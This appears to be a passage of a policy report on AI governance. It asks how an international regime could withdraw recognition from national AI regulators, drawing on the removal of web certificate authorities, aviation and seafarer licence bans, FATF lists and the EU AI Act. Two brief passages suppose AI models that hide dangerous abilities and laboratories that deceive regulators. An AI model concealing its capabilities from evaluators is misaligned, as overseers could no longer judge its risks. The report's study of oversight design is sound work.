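Ryan Hurst, a security engineer, wrote in Unmitigated Risk's *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI* that an isolated incident rarely leads to removal. More typically, he wrote, browsers remove authorities that fail to find the real cause of a mistake, repeat it, or promise improvements that they never make.

Symantec was the largest authority removed in this way. According to SSLMate, one contributing factor was that Symantec let resellers check whether customers controlled the domains they wanted certificates for. Comodo had ended this practice in 2011. In 2017 Google announced that it would gradually withdraw trust from Symantec's certificates, a decision that affected millions of websites. Mozilla's *CA/Additional Trust Changes* shows that Mozilla was still adding restrictions on Symantec's roots in June 2020.

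The Symantec case is encouraging because it shows that a very large issuer can be removed. But Symantec's customers could buy certificates from its competitors. If the American AI regulator were removed, American laboratories could get licences from another country's regulator, such as Canada's, only if the rules allowed it to take over.

Entrust, another well-established authority, followed in 2024. *Upcoming change for Entrust CAs included in the Chrome Root Store* (Dickson, 2024) gave Google's reasons. Entrust had repeatedly broken the Baseline Requirements, in some cases wilfully, and its incident reports were often late and incomplete. It had also adopted new standards late, broken its commitments and tended to blame others. Google had twice let Entrust explain how it would improve, but found the second report only superficially better than the first and little different from promises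 Entrust had already broken.

Google acted because it no longer believed that Entrust would follow the rules. Dickson's list mentions no break-in and no false certificate in a criminal's hands. Acting on lost trust, without waiting for harm, would be a good principle for AI licensing, where the first serious harm could be very large. But a government whose regulator lost its status over late paperwork might well suspect a political motive. Google could answer such a charge by pointing to public incident reports, and an AI certifier would need something comparable.

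Google was also slow to remove Entrust. Dickson described more than six years of similar failures before the decision. Google announced the removal on 27 June 2024 but gave Entrust's customers time to move, and later postponed the start to 12 November to coincide with a new version of Chrome. An AI regulator allowed to keep failing for six years could license several generations of frontier models before it was removed.

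In May 2025 Google announced that it would remove two certificate authorities, Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and NetLock of Hungary. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) cites compliance failures, broken promises to improve and a lack of measurable progress. Chrome would reject certificates that the two companies issued after 31 July, about two months after the announcement, but would still accept older ones.

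The decision affected Taiwan's government as well as Chunghwa's private customers. One of the four names Google told website operators to look for in their certificates was the Executive Yuan, Taiwan's cabinet. Mozilla was separately planning to stop trusting an old Chunghwa root for websites, apparently because of its age. Mozilla's *Postponement of Removal of Websites Trust Bit for ePKI Root CA* reports that Taiwan's digital ministry was preparing about 12,000 new certificates for government websites in duplicate, from Chunghwa and from a second company, Taiwan CA. If either set stopped working, the other would keep the sites online, a backup the Dutch government did not have in 2011.

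Google lets companies override these removals on their own computers. An employer that still trusts Entrust or Chunghwa can install that authority's root certificate, and Chrome will then accept the certificates the authority issues, as before. This is reasonable on the web because the employer and its staff bear most of the risk. Allowing similar overrides in AI licensing would be a mistake, because a cloud provider that kept accepting a removed regulator's licences would expose everyone else to the risk.

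### eMudhra's weak keys in 2026

The most recent removal began on 17 October 2026, when a security researcher reported that eight intermediate keys belonging to eMudhra, an Indian company, were insecure. According to Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026), eMudhra had generated the keys with too little randomness. Anyone who noticed could work out the private keys and impersonate any website. The researcher signed a message with all eight private keys to prove that they could be worked out.

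The browser makers responded much faster than they had to DigiNotar. According to *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), a site set up to explain the problem, Firefox and Chrome blocked the eight certificates the same day, Apple two days later and Microsoft the day after that. Chrome users did not have to restart their browsers. But many other programs needed a software update before they would reject the certificates, and some AI chips might need one too.

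The weakness had existed since April 2025, which gave attackers 18 months to find it. Major browsers accept only certificates that appear in public logs. The logs contained none issued with these keys, so attackers could not have used the keys against people browsing with Chrome or Firefox. Nobody knows whether attackers used the keys against other software, which often does not check the logs.

eMudhra defended its conduct. IANS's *eMudhra to exit global SSL/TLS certificate business after security incident* (2026) quotes the company as having revoked the affected certificates within 14 hours and disclosed the problem promptly. On 22 October eMudhra (2026) announced that it would leave the global website certificate business, which provided about 1 per cent of its revenue. EconoTimes' *Google to Remove emSign ECC Root CA* (2026) reported an initial estimate from the company that about 30,000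 certificates would need replacing.

Google had by then decided to remove one of eMudhra's two roots from Chrome, and it continued to investigate the other. Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2026) announced that Chrome would also stop accepting new certificates under the second root, with a cut-off date of 16 November. Google had not found any weak keys there, but it acted because eMudhra's answers about how it handled keys had not convincingly ruled out a wider problem.

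eMudhra had reported its problem quickly, as Comodo did in 2011, but this time it was not enough. Google expected the company to show that its remaining keys were safe, and did not feel obliged to prove that they were dangerous. This is a demanding standard, though a reasonable one when only the issuer has the evidence. An AI certifier would often be in the same position, because a regulator could refuse to show how it had assessed a laboratory, perhaps on grounds of national security. If refusing to answer carried no penalty, every regulator with something to hide would refuse.

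The order in which Google acted is also worth copying. It blocked the eight keys within hours, when the danger was clear, and took longer to decide the company's future. An AI certifier could likewise use suspension to act quickly while it makes the longer-term decision.

### How often removals happen

Web engineers call the removal of an authority "distrust". In Unmitigated Risk's *Exploring Browser Distrust*, Hurst estimated that it happens about once every 1.23 years, but his list of 14 cases between 2011 and 2024 is closer to one a year. The list includes some milder measures, such as those against TurkTrust and ANSSI, whose roots Mozilla did not remove. It predates the decisions on Chunghwa and NetLock, announced jointly in 2025, and on eMudhra in 2026. Adding these, with the joint announcement counted as one case, brings the total to 16 in 16 calendar years.

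AI regulators would probably be removed less often than certificate authorities, because there would be fewer of them. Suppose that browsers trust 50 authorities and remove one a year, or 2 per cent. At the same rate, a list of ten AI regulators would lose one every five years on average, and would have about a 13 per cent chance of losing none in a decade. The rate could be higher, since national regulators would face more political pressure than most certificate companies. But removing one would also take more courage than removing NetLock, so a long period without removals might only mean that nobody was willing to remove a regulator that broke the rules.

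## How do states stop recognising another state's licences?

Browser makers are private companies with no treaty obligations to the governments whose certificate authorities they remove. States often do have treaty obligations to the states whose licences they refuse, and those states can retaliate. Even so, states have refused each other's licences for decades. Most of the experience comes from aviation, because aircraft and pilots licensed in one country operate in many others.

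### The duty to recognise aviation licences

Article 33 of the 1944 Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, obliges each member state to recognise the airworthiness certificates and crew licences that other members issue for aircraft on their registers. This duty applies only if the requirements behind them are at least as strict as the minimum set by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency. Spain cannot re-examine every foreign pilot who lands in Madrid, so it relies on the pilot's home regulator, much as a cloud provider would rely on a foreign AI regulator.

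Article 33 bases recognition on a regulator's requirements, so read literally, it would entitle a regulator with strict rules to recognition even if it ignored them. An AI treaty that copied the article should add that the regulator must have followed its rules. Otherwise the laboratory that skipped its evaluation could insist that other countries accept its licence, on the grounds that its own country's law was adequate.

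### The American ban on foreign DC-10s

On 25 May 1979 an American Airlines DC-10 lost its left engine while taking off from Chicago, and the crash killed all 271 people on board. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, ordered inspections, which found cracks in the engine mountings of other DC-10s. Investigators traced a pattern of cracks to mechanics who had used a forklift to remove the engine and its mounting in one piece, against the manufacturer's advice. But the damage to one United Airlines aircraft apparently had another cause, and on 5 June the FAA confirmed that the first inspections had missed cracks in two more aircraft. The next day it grounded every American DC-10, then banned foreign DC-10s from American airspace.

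European governments had also suspended their DC-10 certificates, but they restored them sooner. Representatives of 14 countries met in Zurich on 18 June and approved an inspection and maintenance programme, with three FAA officials observing. The British regulator let its DC-10s fly again the next day under strict conditions, and other European states did the same. On 25 June the Europeans asked the United States to lift its ban, citing Article 33. The Americans refused, relying on Article 9, which lets a state close its airspace temporarily in an emergency. The ban lasted until 13 July, when the FAA ended its own suspension of the DC-10.

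British Caledonian and several other European airlines challenged the ban in court. In *British Caledonian Airways Limited v. Langhorne Bond* (1981), the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the ban had violated the United States' aviation agreements and an American statute that required the FAA to respect them. Under Article 33, a state could reject a foreign airworthiness certificate only if the issuing state had failed to observe the minimum standards. The FAA had never claimed that any European regulator had failed to do so. Its lawyer told the court that it was holding the accusation in reserve in case its other arguments lost. Judge Robb accepted that the accusation was diplomatically sensitive, but wrote that a government that wanted to rely on it "must grasp that nettle".

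The court also rejected the argument based on Article 9. In its view, that article lets a state keep all aircraft out of an area because of conditions on the ground, but not ban one type of aircraft because the state doubts its safety.

The FAA's better argument was that foreign certificates depended on its own approval of the DC-10's design, and so lost their basis when it suspended that approval. The court did not decide whether this could ever be enough, because nobody had shown that the Europeans had relied on the American approval. The British regulator had treated it as a useful starting point and then demanded more evidence, including on metal fatigue. A similar argument could arise over AI licences if several regulators accepted the same evaluator's report on a model and the evaluator later withdrew it.

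The judgment came too late to return any aircraft to service, but its central rule would be good for AI. Requiring a government to name a regulator's failure before rejecting its licences makes it harder to block a foreign competitor on the pretext of safety. The court did not have to decide whether the European regulators met the standards, and it suggested that judges might have to stay out of the dispute once governments had begun formal consultations on that question.

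The rule works less well when a product is dangerous but no regulator is at fault. Suppose researchers discover that a common training method produces models that can hide dangerous abilities. Every licence for a run using that method might be legitimate, yet other states would have good reason to want the runs stopped at once. An AI treaty would need a separate emergency power for such cases. It could apply equally to laboratories in all countries and lapse after a few weeks, so that nobody could use it to quietly remove a regulator.

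### ICAO's audits

To invoke the exception in Article 33, a state needs evidence about how another state's regulator works. ICAO collects it through its Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* lists the eight elements of oversight that the auditors examine, including the country's aviation laws, the training of its inspectors, its licensing procedures and its record of resolving safety problems. The country then gets a score for how fully it has put the required oversight into effect.

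ICAO's most serious finding is a "significant safety concern", which means that a state lets the holder of a licence or approval use it without meeting the minimum requirements, creating an immediate risk to international aviation. This is close to what improper issuance would mean in an AI agreement. But ICAO cannot ban an airline or cancel a licence, so other states have to decide what to do about its findings.

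A country can fix its auditors' most urgent finding without convincing other states that its whole regulator is reliable. In early 2024, ICAO found that Armenia was certifying airlines under outdated requirements and without a systematic procedure. Armenia had resolved this by August, according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/3137* (2024). But the EU had banned Armenian airlines in 2020, and in November 2024 its experts still found too little evidence to relax the ban.

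### The American ratings

The FAA runs its own programme for judging foreign regulators. It assesses countries whose airlines fly to the United States, want to do so, or sell seats jointly with American airlines. According to the FAA's *IASA Results Definitions*, a Category 1 country oversees its airlines in line with ICAO standards and a Category 2 country does not. Failings such as inadequate laws, untrained staff or poor records can put a country in Category 2. An excellent airline can therefore suffer if its regulator is weak.

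When a country is in Category 2, those of its airlines that already fly to the United States may continue at their current level under closer surveillance, but they cannot add or change services. Its other airlines cannot start flying there. Both groups can get round the restriction by hiring an aircraft with its crew from an American airline or a suitably authorised airline from a Category 1 country.

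An AI certifier could copy the freeze by continuing to recognise licences from a regulator it doubted for training runs up to the size that regulator had already approved, but not for larger ones. This would spare most of the country's developers and still stop the regulator from licensing the next generation of models. However, it would be too lenient if existing models were already dangerous.

The United States has downgraded the aviation safety ratings of some large countries. India fell to Category 2 in January 2014 and recovered in 2015, according to EconoTimes' *FAA's Latest Published Results List Places India in Category 1* (2026). The same article reported that the FAA was due to review India again in mid-November 2026. Mexico lost its top rating in May 2021 and regained it in September 2023, after the FAA had sent experts several times to help, according to the FAA's *Federal Aviation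 Administration Returns Mexico to Highest Aviation Safety Status* (2023). Helping the regulator was sensible, because a downgrade alone does not train inspectors.

Thailand waited much longer. In 2015, ICAO identified a significant safety concern there, and the FAA downgraded the country over a shortage of technical officers and problems with certifying the transport of hazardous goods. Thailand resolved ICAO's concern in 2017 and hoped to regain the American rating by 2018. According to The Star's *US reinstates Thailand's top aviation safety rating* (2025), the FAA restored the rating only in April 2025.

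A country may be missing from the FAA's published ratings simply because the FAA has no current reason to assess it. An FAA policy notice explains that in 2013 the agency started dropping countries whose regulators had little contact with it and whose airlines had not served the United States or sold seats jointly with American airlines for four years. A list of AI regulators should mark such countries "not assessed", so that no cloud provider assumes they have been approved.

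### The EU's list of banned airlines

Through its Air Safety List, published since 2006, the European Commission can ban a single airline for its own failings or every airline that a particular national authority has certified. The Brussels Times' *Algeria ban contrasts with Kyrgyzstan progress in EU air safety update* (2026) reported that 154 airlines were banned in June 2026, of which 126 came from 16 countries whose authorities the Commission considered inadequate. Another 22 were Russian, and the remaining six were individual cases.

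The European Commission decides on airline bans with advice from the EU Air Safety Committee, which is made up of the member states. The committee normally meets two or three times a year and has a special procedure for emergencies, according to the Commission's *EU Air Safety List*. Before a ban, the airline can see the evidence, reply in writing and speak at a hearing.

Air Tanzania's case shows the steps. In April 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) refused the airline permission to fly to the EU because it had not shown that it met safety standards. In May, the Commission asked Tanzania's regulator for documents, which showed that inspectors were poorly trained and safety problems had been left unresolved for long periods. The airline and the regulator appeared before the committee in November. Asked for the underlying cause of its most serious failing, the airline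 named 16 lesser failings, which also needed explaining. The regulator said that 11 of the 19 problems had been solved but offered no evidence. In December, the Commission banned the airline and planned an inspection of the regulator.

The ban came about eight months after EASA's refusal, which is quite fast for a contested decision. The refusal kept the airline out in the meantime. An AI certifier could likewise refuse new licences while it investigated, which would remove much of a regulator's incentive to drag out the hearing.

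Countries on the list have to prove they have improved. Iraq, which has two banned airlines, asked to postpone an EU inspection from early 2024 to late 2024, and then to 2025. The delay did not get the airlines off the list. If the EU had needed fresh evidence to keep each ban in place, Iraq could have benefited from keeping the inspectors out.

Kyrgyzstan's airlines stayed on the list for almost 20 years, from October 2006 to June 2026. As late as 2024, the Commission found that the country had too few inspectors and had not checked some airlines at all. The EU then planned a training project for 2025, and the Kyrgyz regulator suspended the certificates of five local airlines, leaving seven. ch-aviation's *EU lifts ban on Kyrgyz carriers, adds Air Express Algeria* (2026) described these suspensions as part of the effort to get the ban lifted. An AI regulator trying to regain recognition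 could similarly withdraw the licences it should never have granted.

The EU can exempt individual airlines when it bans those certified by a bad regulator. Its December 2024 list covered all airlines certified in Angola except TAAG Angola Airlines and Heli Malongo. A similar exception for AI would let an honest laboratory continue operating if foreign evaluators had examined it directly. The laboratory would have to give those evaluators access, which could expose its secrets. Trager and colleagues preferred national inspection because of this risk.

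Europeans seem to accept the system. The European Commission's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026) reports a survey in which 75 per cent of Europeans trusted the EU to update the list without political or economic influence. But the list protects Europeans, and Angolans or Russians might have answered differently.

### Pakistan's genuine licences and doubtful examinations

On 22 May 2020 a Pakistan International Airlines (PIA) aircraft crashed in Karachi, killing 97 of the people on board and a girl on the ground. In June the aviation minister, Ghulam Sarwar Khan, presented a preliminary report to parliament and said that about 40 per cent of the country's pilots held fake licences. According to GBH's *Pakistan to ground 150 pilots for cheating to get licenses* (2020), he said the pilots had not taken the required examinations themselves. Officials who spoke anonymously said some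 had bribed qualified people to sit the papers for them.

The minister later put the number at 262 pilots, 141 of them at PIA. Arab News' *EU safety agency suspends Pakistani airlines’ European authorization for six months* (2020) reported that Pakistan had 860 pilots, so this was about 30 per cent of them. The Pakistan Civil Aviation Authority, which had issued the licences, had stronger evidence against 34 PIA pilots. It suspended them and asked them to explain how they had apparently flown an aircraft and sat a written examination on the same day.

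Within days, on 30 June, EASA suspended permission for PIA and a smaller airline, Vision Air, to fly to the EU, initially for six months. It cited an investigation that it said had revealed that "a large share of pilot licenses issued in Pakistan are invalid" (RFE/RL, 2020). It also doubted Pakistan's ability to ensure that its airlines met international standards. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Updated information on Pakistan International Airlines* (2020) says that Britain suspended PIA the same day because it was legally required to follow EASA's decision. The FAA moved Pakistan to Category 2 on 15 July, when no airline was operating scheduled flights between Pakistan and the United States.

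Foreign regulators asked about the Pakistani pilots who worked for their airlines. Hassan Nasir Jamy, the head of the Pakistani regulator, answered Oman's inquiry on 13 July. Dawn's *All licences issued to pilots are genuine* (2020) quotes his letter, in which he said that all the commercial and airline pilot licences his authority had issued were "genuine and validly issued". He also admitted to "discrepancies pertaining to the computer-based examination", which was one of the steps towards a licence. Pilots affected by the discrepancies had been taken off duty until they could clear themselves.

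The licences described as "genuine and validly issued" were probably genuine, because the regulator had issued them. In the terms used for AI licences, they were authentic. Whether they were also legitimate depended on who had sat the examinations, and the letter conceded that something had gone wrong there. Oman could not have found out whether a pilot knew the material by checking signatures and stamps.

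Jamy also wrote that the regulator had cleared 96 of the 104 pilots that foreign authorities and airlines had asked about. The count later rose to 166 out of 176, according to The National's *Pakistan says licences of most pilots working abroad are genuine*. These figures suggest that the minister had exaggerated, or at least that pilots working abroad were less affected. But the regulator clearing the pilots had also run the faulty examinations. Jamy was both its head and secretary of the government's aviation division, so he was hardly independent. The foreign authorities could not easily tell whether the review was careful or an attempt to limit the damage.

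Although the affair was partly a cover-up, a Pakistani minister had disclosed the problem in public, and Jamy pointed out that Pakistan had raised the matter voluntarily. The penalty still came quickly, which might lead another government to keep quiet, just as a certificate authority might if browsers removed it for reporting its own mistakes. EASA could hardly have ignored the minister's speech, but promising shorter penalties to regulators that disclose problems would make future disclosures more likely.

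The suspension was meant to last six months but lasted almost four and a half years. EASA wanted verifiable evidence that the Pakistani regulator could supervise the country's airlines, so replacing the suspect pilots would not have been enough. EU inspectors visited in November 2023 and found that the regulator had a critical shortage of inspectors. At a follow-up meeting in September 2024, experts from the Commission, EASA and the member states reviewed the regulator's plan and carried out unplanned remote checks. They found that the regulator had solved the shortage and taken steps to prevent conflicts of interest between inspectors and airlines. Some weaknesses remained, including inspectors who still needed experience, but the experts considered none of them serious.

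EASA lifted the suspension in November 2024, saying it had "re-established sufficient confidence" in the regulator's oversight, according to the Oman Observer's *EU lifts four-year ban on Pakistan state airline*. PIA resumed flights to Paris in January 2025. DW reports that officials estimated the lost revenue at about $150 million a year, which would come to more than $600 million over the whole suspension.

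Britain, by then outside the EU system, removed PIA from its own list in July 2025. The FAA completed a week-long audit in Karachi that September, as described in Arab News' *Aviation watchdog wraps up Pakistan safety review* (2025). According to EconoTimes, the FAA's results page still dated from April 2025 in mid-November 2026, so the FAA had not yet published a rating from the audit.

PIA kept some British routes during the ban by chartering aircraft. From August 2020 the British regulator let it sell flights from Islamabad to Birmingham and Manchester on aircraft from Hi Fly, an EU airline, so another regulator supervised the flights. A laboratory whose home regulator had been removed could similarly rent a data centre abroad and apply to the regulator there. This would be acceptable only if the second regulator did its own examination of the laboratory instead of relying on the first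 regulator's file.

### Seafarers' certificates

Ships' officers also carry licences across borders, but countries do not recognise these licences by default. Under STCW, the international convention on seafarers' training, a country that wants to employ foreign officers on ships under its flag must first satisfy itself that the issuing country's training and certification meet the standard. It then endorses each officer's certificate. For EU countries, the European Maritime Safety Agency inspects the training system abroad, and the Commission decides on recognition for all of them.

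The agency began inspecting the Philippines in 2006 and found serious deficiencies over many years. In December 2021 the Commission warned that it would stop recognising the country's certificates unless the Philippines made substantial improvements. On 31 March 2023 the Commission decided to continue recognising them, after what it considered serious efforts by the Philippines. About 50,000 Filipino masters and officers were working on EU-flagged ships at the time, so withdrawal would have hurt European shipowners as well.

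Georgia, a much smaller supplier of seafarers, lost EU recognition in 2010 and regained it in 2013. The contrast with the Philippines suggests that a country is less likely to lose recognition if others depend on its licence holders, although two cases with different deficiencies cannot prove this. The warning to the Philippines may also have been more useful than withdrawal, because it gave the country a strong reason to act while it still had recognition to lose.

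EU law also limits the effect of a withdrawal. Officers can generally keep working under endorsements that an EU country has already given their certificates, but that country cannot endorse new certificates from the issuer that lost recognition.

### The Financial Action Task Force's lists

Members of the Financial Action Task Force, the anti-money-laundering body on which Trager and colleagues based part of their AI proposal, assess each other. The task force publishes two lists of countries with serious weaknesses, but it does not issue or recognise licences. Countries on the "grey list" have agreed to a plan to fix their problems and are monitored more closely. The task force asks its members to apply extra checks to transactions with countries on the "black list" and, in the worst cases, to take countermeasures. Banks then do much of the enforcing, because dealing with a listed country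 takes more time and carries more risk.

Pakistan was on the grey list from June 2018 to October 2022. To leave, it had to complete two action plans with 34 items in total, and then host inspectors, who checked that the reforms were in place and likely to last. A numbered plan is fairer to the listed country than a general demand to restore confidence, because the country can track its progress. It also makes it harder for those assessing the country to add new conditions for political reasons.

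The task force decides by consensus, which makes it hard to act against a powerful member. It suspended Russia's membership in February 2023 over the invasion of Ukraine, but did not put Russia on either list at the time. An AI certifier that worked by consensus would presumably have the same difficulty with the United States or China.

### Assessment bodies under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has a procedure for removing organisations that certify AI systems, though it does not license frontier models. Some high-risk systems, such as certain biometric ones, need a certificate from a "notified body" before a company can sell them. A notified body is an assessment organisation, often private, that a member state has approved and notified to the Commission. If it stops meeting the requirements, the member state must restrict, suspend or withdraw its approval, depending on how serious the failure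 is.

The Act, as adopted in 2024, also deals with a member state that protects a bad assessor. Under Article 37, the Commission investigates when there are reasons to doubt an assessor's competence. If it finds that the assessor does not meet the requirements, it asks the member state to correct this. If the state does not, the Commission can suspend, restrict or withdraw the assessor's designation, after a committee of member states has voted on the measure. The Commission has no such power over the companies on the EU's trusted lists, where only the national supervisory body can change an entry.

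Under Article 36, certificates that a notified body should never have issued must be withdrawn. If the body loses its designation altogether, its other certificates can stay valid for nine months on two conditions. The authority in the AI company's home country must confirm that the system poses no risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and another notified body must take responsibility for the system in writing and finish its own assessment within 12 months of the designation being withdrawn. The authority can extend the nine months in three-month steps, up to 12 months in total.

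These rules have applied only since August 2025, so they have a much shorter track record than the aviation lists. They also let the Commission remove only the assessor, while the national authority that approved it keeps its role and can approve others. A national authority would probably issue frontier licences itself, so an international certifier would need the power to act against that authority directly.

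### Who judges, how long it takes and what restores recognition

| Case | Who judges | How long it took | What restores recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| US ban on foreign DC-10s | The FAA, with a US court reviewing the ban later | 37 days | The FAA's decision that the type could fly again |
| US aviation ratings | The FAA | Mexico over two years, Thailand over nine | A new FAA assessment |
| EU Air Safety List | The Commission, advised by member states | Kyrgyzstan almost 20 years | Evidence of better oversight |
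| EASA's suspension of PIA | EASA | Almost four and a half years | Verified evidence that the regulator could oversee its airlines |
| Seafarers' certificates | The Commission, after inspections by an EU agency | Georgia about three years; the Philippines kept its recognition | A new evaluation |
| Financial Action Task Force | Its members, by consensus | Pakistan over four years | A completed action plan and a visit |
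| AI Act's notified bodies | The member state, then the Commission | No deadline for the Commission to act | Meeting the requirements for designation again |

The countries or bodies that rely on the licences usually make the decision themselves. They can act fast, as EASA did, but they can also reach different conclusions from the same facts. Pakistan regained the EU's confidence eight months before Britain's, and Thailand satisfied ICAO about eight years before it satisfied the FAA. If each state kept its own list of AI regulators, a laboratory with a doubtful licence could look for a data centre in a country that still recognised it.

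Restoration usually takes years because the regulator must hire and train people, then show that they do the work. An airline can resume its routes after four years with much the same aircraft, but a laboratory that could not train large models for that long would fall far behind the frontier. Its government would know this when deciding whether to accept the penalty or leave the agreement. An AI certifier could reduce the pressure to leave by giving the regulator a written plan and restoring its authority in stages, starting with smaller training runs.

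Refusing to recognise a licence protects the refusing state much better in aviation than in AI. A banned aircraft cannot land in Paris, so it no longer endangers people there, even if its own regulator considers it safe. A state that refuses to recognise an AI licence is still exposed to the model's risks if the laboratory trains it in its own country on chips the laboratory already owns.

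## What would count as improper licensing, and how would it be found?

In the DC-10 case, the American court expected a government to name a foreign regulator's failure before rejecting that regulator's certificates. Anyone who wanted to remove an AI regulator would likewise have to show which rule it had broken, and most of the evidence would be in the regulator's own files.

### Six kinds of improper licence

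An issuer acts improperly when it grants a licence in breach of the rules that bind it, whether by mistake, on purpose or because it has been compromised. The table sorts the ways this could happen. Its entries are inferences from the web and aviation cases. "Repair" means that the regulator fixes the fault and keeps its authority.

| What went wrong | Evidence that would prove it | Response |
|---|---|---|
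| A thief signed with the regulator's key | A valid licence that is missing from the regulator's records, or traces of a break-in | Suspend the stolen key at once, then repair with a new one; remove the regulator if it hid the theft |
| An official made a clerical error | A file that supports a different licence from the one the regulator signed | Repair; suspend if the errors continue |
| The regulator skipped a required evaluation | No results in the file from before the signature, and none in the evaluators' records | Suspend; remove if the regulator knew, or does it again |
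| The regulator lowered its standards for a national champion | Stricter treatment of other laboratories with similar results, or repeated failures when a second body tests the models | Suspend for the largest training runs; remove if the pattern continues |
| The regulator licensed something outside its remit | The licence itself, compared with the trusted-issuer list | Refuse the licence and repair; suspend if it persists |
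| The government ordered the regulator to sign | The order, or testimony from officials who saw it | Suspend until the government withdraws the order; remove if it refuses |

A licence outside the regulator's remit is the easiest kind of improper licence to detect, because software can compare it with the limits on the trusted-issuer list. Most other cases require somebody to investigate how the regulator came to sign the licence. For instance, a missing evaluation report could mean that nobody ran the tests, or only that somebody misfiled the results. The evaluators should keep their own dated copy of the report, which would usually show whether they ran the tests.

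Favouritism towards a national champion (a company the government wants to succeed against foreign rivals) is much harder to prove. The licence file will contain an evaluation and plausible reasons for accepting it, so one generous decision proves very little. A certifier would need to compare several decisions, and a country with only two frontier laboratories may not have made enough of them.

A rule for web certificates could help when a government gives its regulator orders. If national law conflicts with the CA/Browser Forum's requirements (2026), a certificate authority may depart from them only as far as the law makes necessary. Before issuing any certificate on that basis, it must notify the Forum and publish which law applies and what it has changed. An AI regulator under government orders could likewise be required to warn the certifier before signing a licence. Other countries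 could then refuse the licence without accusing the regulator's staff of wrongdoing.

A government might secretly order its regulator to grant a licence. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests that laboratories could submit regular statements from, say, five employees in different divisions that no banned research is under way. Officials at a regulator could similarly declare that nobody had ordered them to grant a licence, so a government hiding such an order would need several people to lie.

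A regulator can also follow every rule and still license a laboratory that has deceived it. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes four levels of assurance, and at the highest level auditors could rule out serious deception by the laboratory. The top two levels are not yet feasible, so laboratories will probably fool honest regulators sometimes. Other countries should reject a licence obtained this way, but they would have no reason to punish the regulator.

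### Why nobody would complain

The owner of a website knows which certificates it asked for, so it can recognise a false one, but it may not look. Between February 2024 and August 2025 Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued 12 certificates without permission for 1.1.1.1, an address the internet company Cloudflare uses for a public service that looks up domain names. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) explains how the company missed them, although they appeared in public logs and Cloudflare sells a service that monitors those logs. Its system did not raise alerts for certificates that named a numerical address, and Cloudflare had not turned on alerts for all its own domains.

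An outsider reported the false certificates on 1 September 2025. The right team at Cloudflare saw a report two days later and identified nine of them within an hour and a half. Cloudflare called the discovery lucky because most programs that use its service don't require certificates to be in the logs, so Fina could have left these out. Fina said that it had entered the wrong addresses during internal tests and that the private keys had never left its control, but Cloudflare had no way to check this.

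Nobody is in Cloudflare's position when a regulator issues a lax AI licence. The laboratory wanted the licence, and the cloud provider earns money from the training run. The people the model might harm are spread around the world and don't know that the regulator skipped a test. A rival laboratory has a motive to complain, especially if it spent months on its own evaluation, but it cannot see the regulator's file. A public log of licences would help it spot a forgery or a licence for an oversized run, but not a skipped evaluation.

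### How many licences to check

If nobody complains about an improper licence, somebody has to look for it. Auditors often check a random sample, but a sample can easily miss the problem, as the CNNIC case shows. According to Mozilla, each certificate authority had to check its own work at least once a quarter by auditing a random sample of the certificates it had issued since the previous sample. The sample had to contain one certificate or 3 per cent of the total, whichever was greater.

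CNNIC's certificate was valid for 23 days, none of which fell in an audit period, so Mozilla concluded that only sampling in the next period could have found it. A 3 per cent sample has about a 3 per cent chance of including any particular certificate. Even if the sample had included CNNIC's, the certificate would have expired by then, and Mozilla thought many auditors would therefore have recorded no formal fault. In that case Mozilla would never have heard about it.

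The self-audit rule was weakest for small issuers, and AI regulators would be small issuers. Markham (2017), in *Changing numbers of self-audited certificates*, pointed out that an authority could issue 33 certificates and still check only one. He proposed checking at least five, or all of them if the authority had issued fewer.

Even an audit of five licences can easily miss improper ones. Suppose an AI regulator has issued twenty licences, two of them improper, and an auditor picks five at random. The probability that the first improper licence is among the 15 not picked is 15/20. If it is, the probability that the second is also not picked is 14/19. The auditor therefore misses both with a probability of 15/20 × 14/19, or about 55 per cent, and catches at least one about 45 per cent of the time.

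| Licences checked, out of twenty | Chance of catching the only improper one | Chance of catching at least one of two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 5 | 25% | 45% |
| 10 | 50% | 76% |
| 15 | 75% | 95% |
| 20 | 100% | 100% |

These figures assume that the auditor recognises an improper licence after reading its file. If the auditor had a 50 per cent chance of missing each one, a review of all twenty would catch at least one of the two 75 per cent of the time, which is no better than a perfect review of ten.

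A large certificate authority issues too many certificates for anyone to review by hand, but AI licences would be few enough for a certifier to read the file on each one. The certifier should do this early, because a training run might last three months and an annual audit could easily come after the laboratory had finished the model. The rules should state that an improper licence counts against the regulator even after it expires.

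### The fear of exposing secrets

Governments would object that a full review lets foreign auditors read about every frontier model in the country. The United Nations paper on verification calls this a trade-off between transparency and security, and notes that even a data centre's location or capacity can reveal something of strategic value.

Sampling only partly protects a government's secrets. An auditor who reads five files out of twenty sees only a quarter of the files, but the regulator cannot know in advance which five will be drawn. A government that agrees to random sampling must therefore be willing to show any of its files, including the one it most wants to hide.

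A better compromise would be to check every file lightly and a few closely. The light check would confirm that evaluation results exist, predate the licence and are signed by the evaluators. This would catch most skipped evaluations and clerical errors without requiring technical secrets. For the close check, *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests showing the most sensitive material only to some auditors, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. A regulator could offer the same terms in its own offices.

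### What outside auditors could learn about a regulator

Researchers have developed many ways to check compliance with an AI agreement, mostly for use on laboratories and states. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent methods: security features in the chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. It does not examine which organisations should do the checking. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, but only four would have an authority approve training runs in advance. Any judgement of how well these methods would work on the authority itself therefore rests largely on inference.

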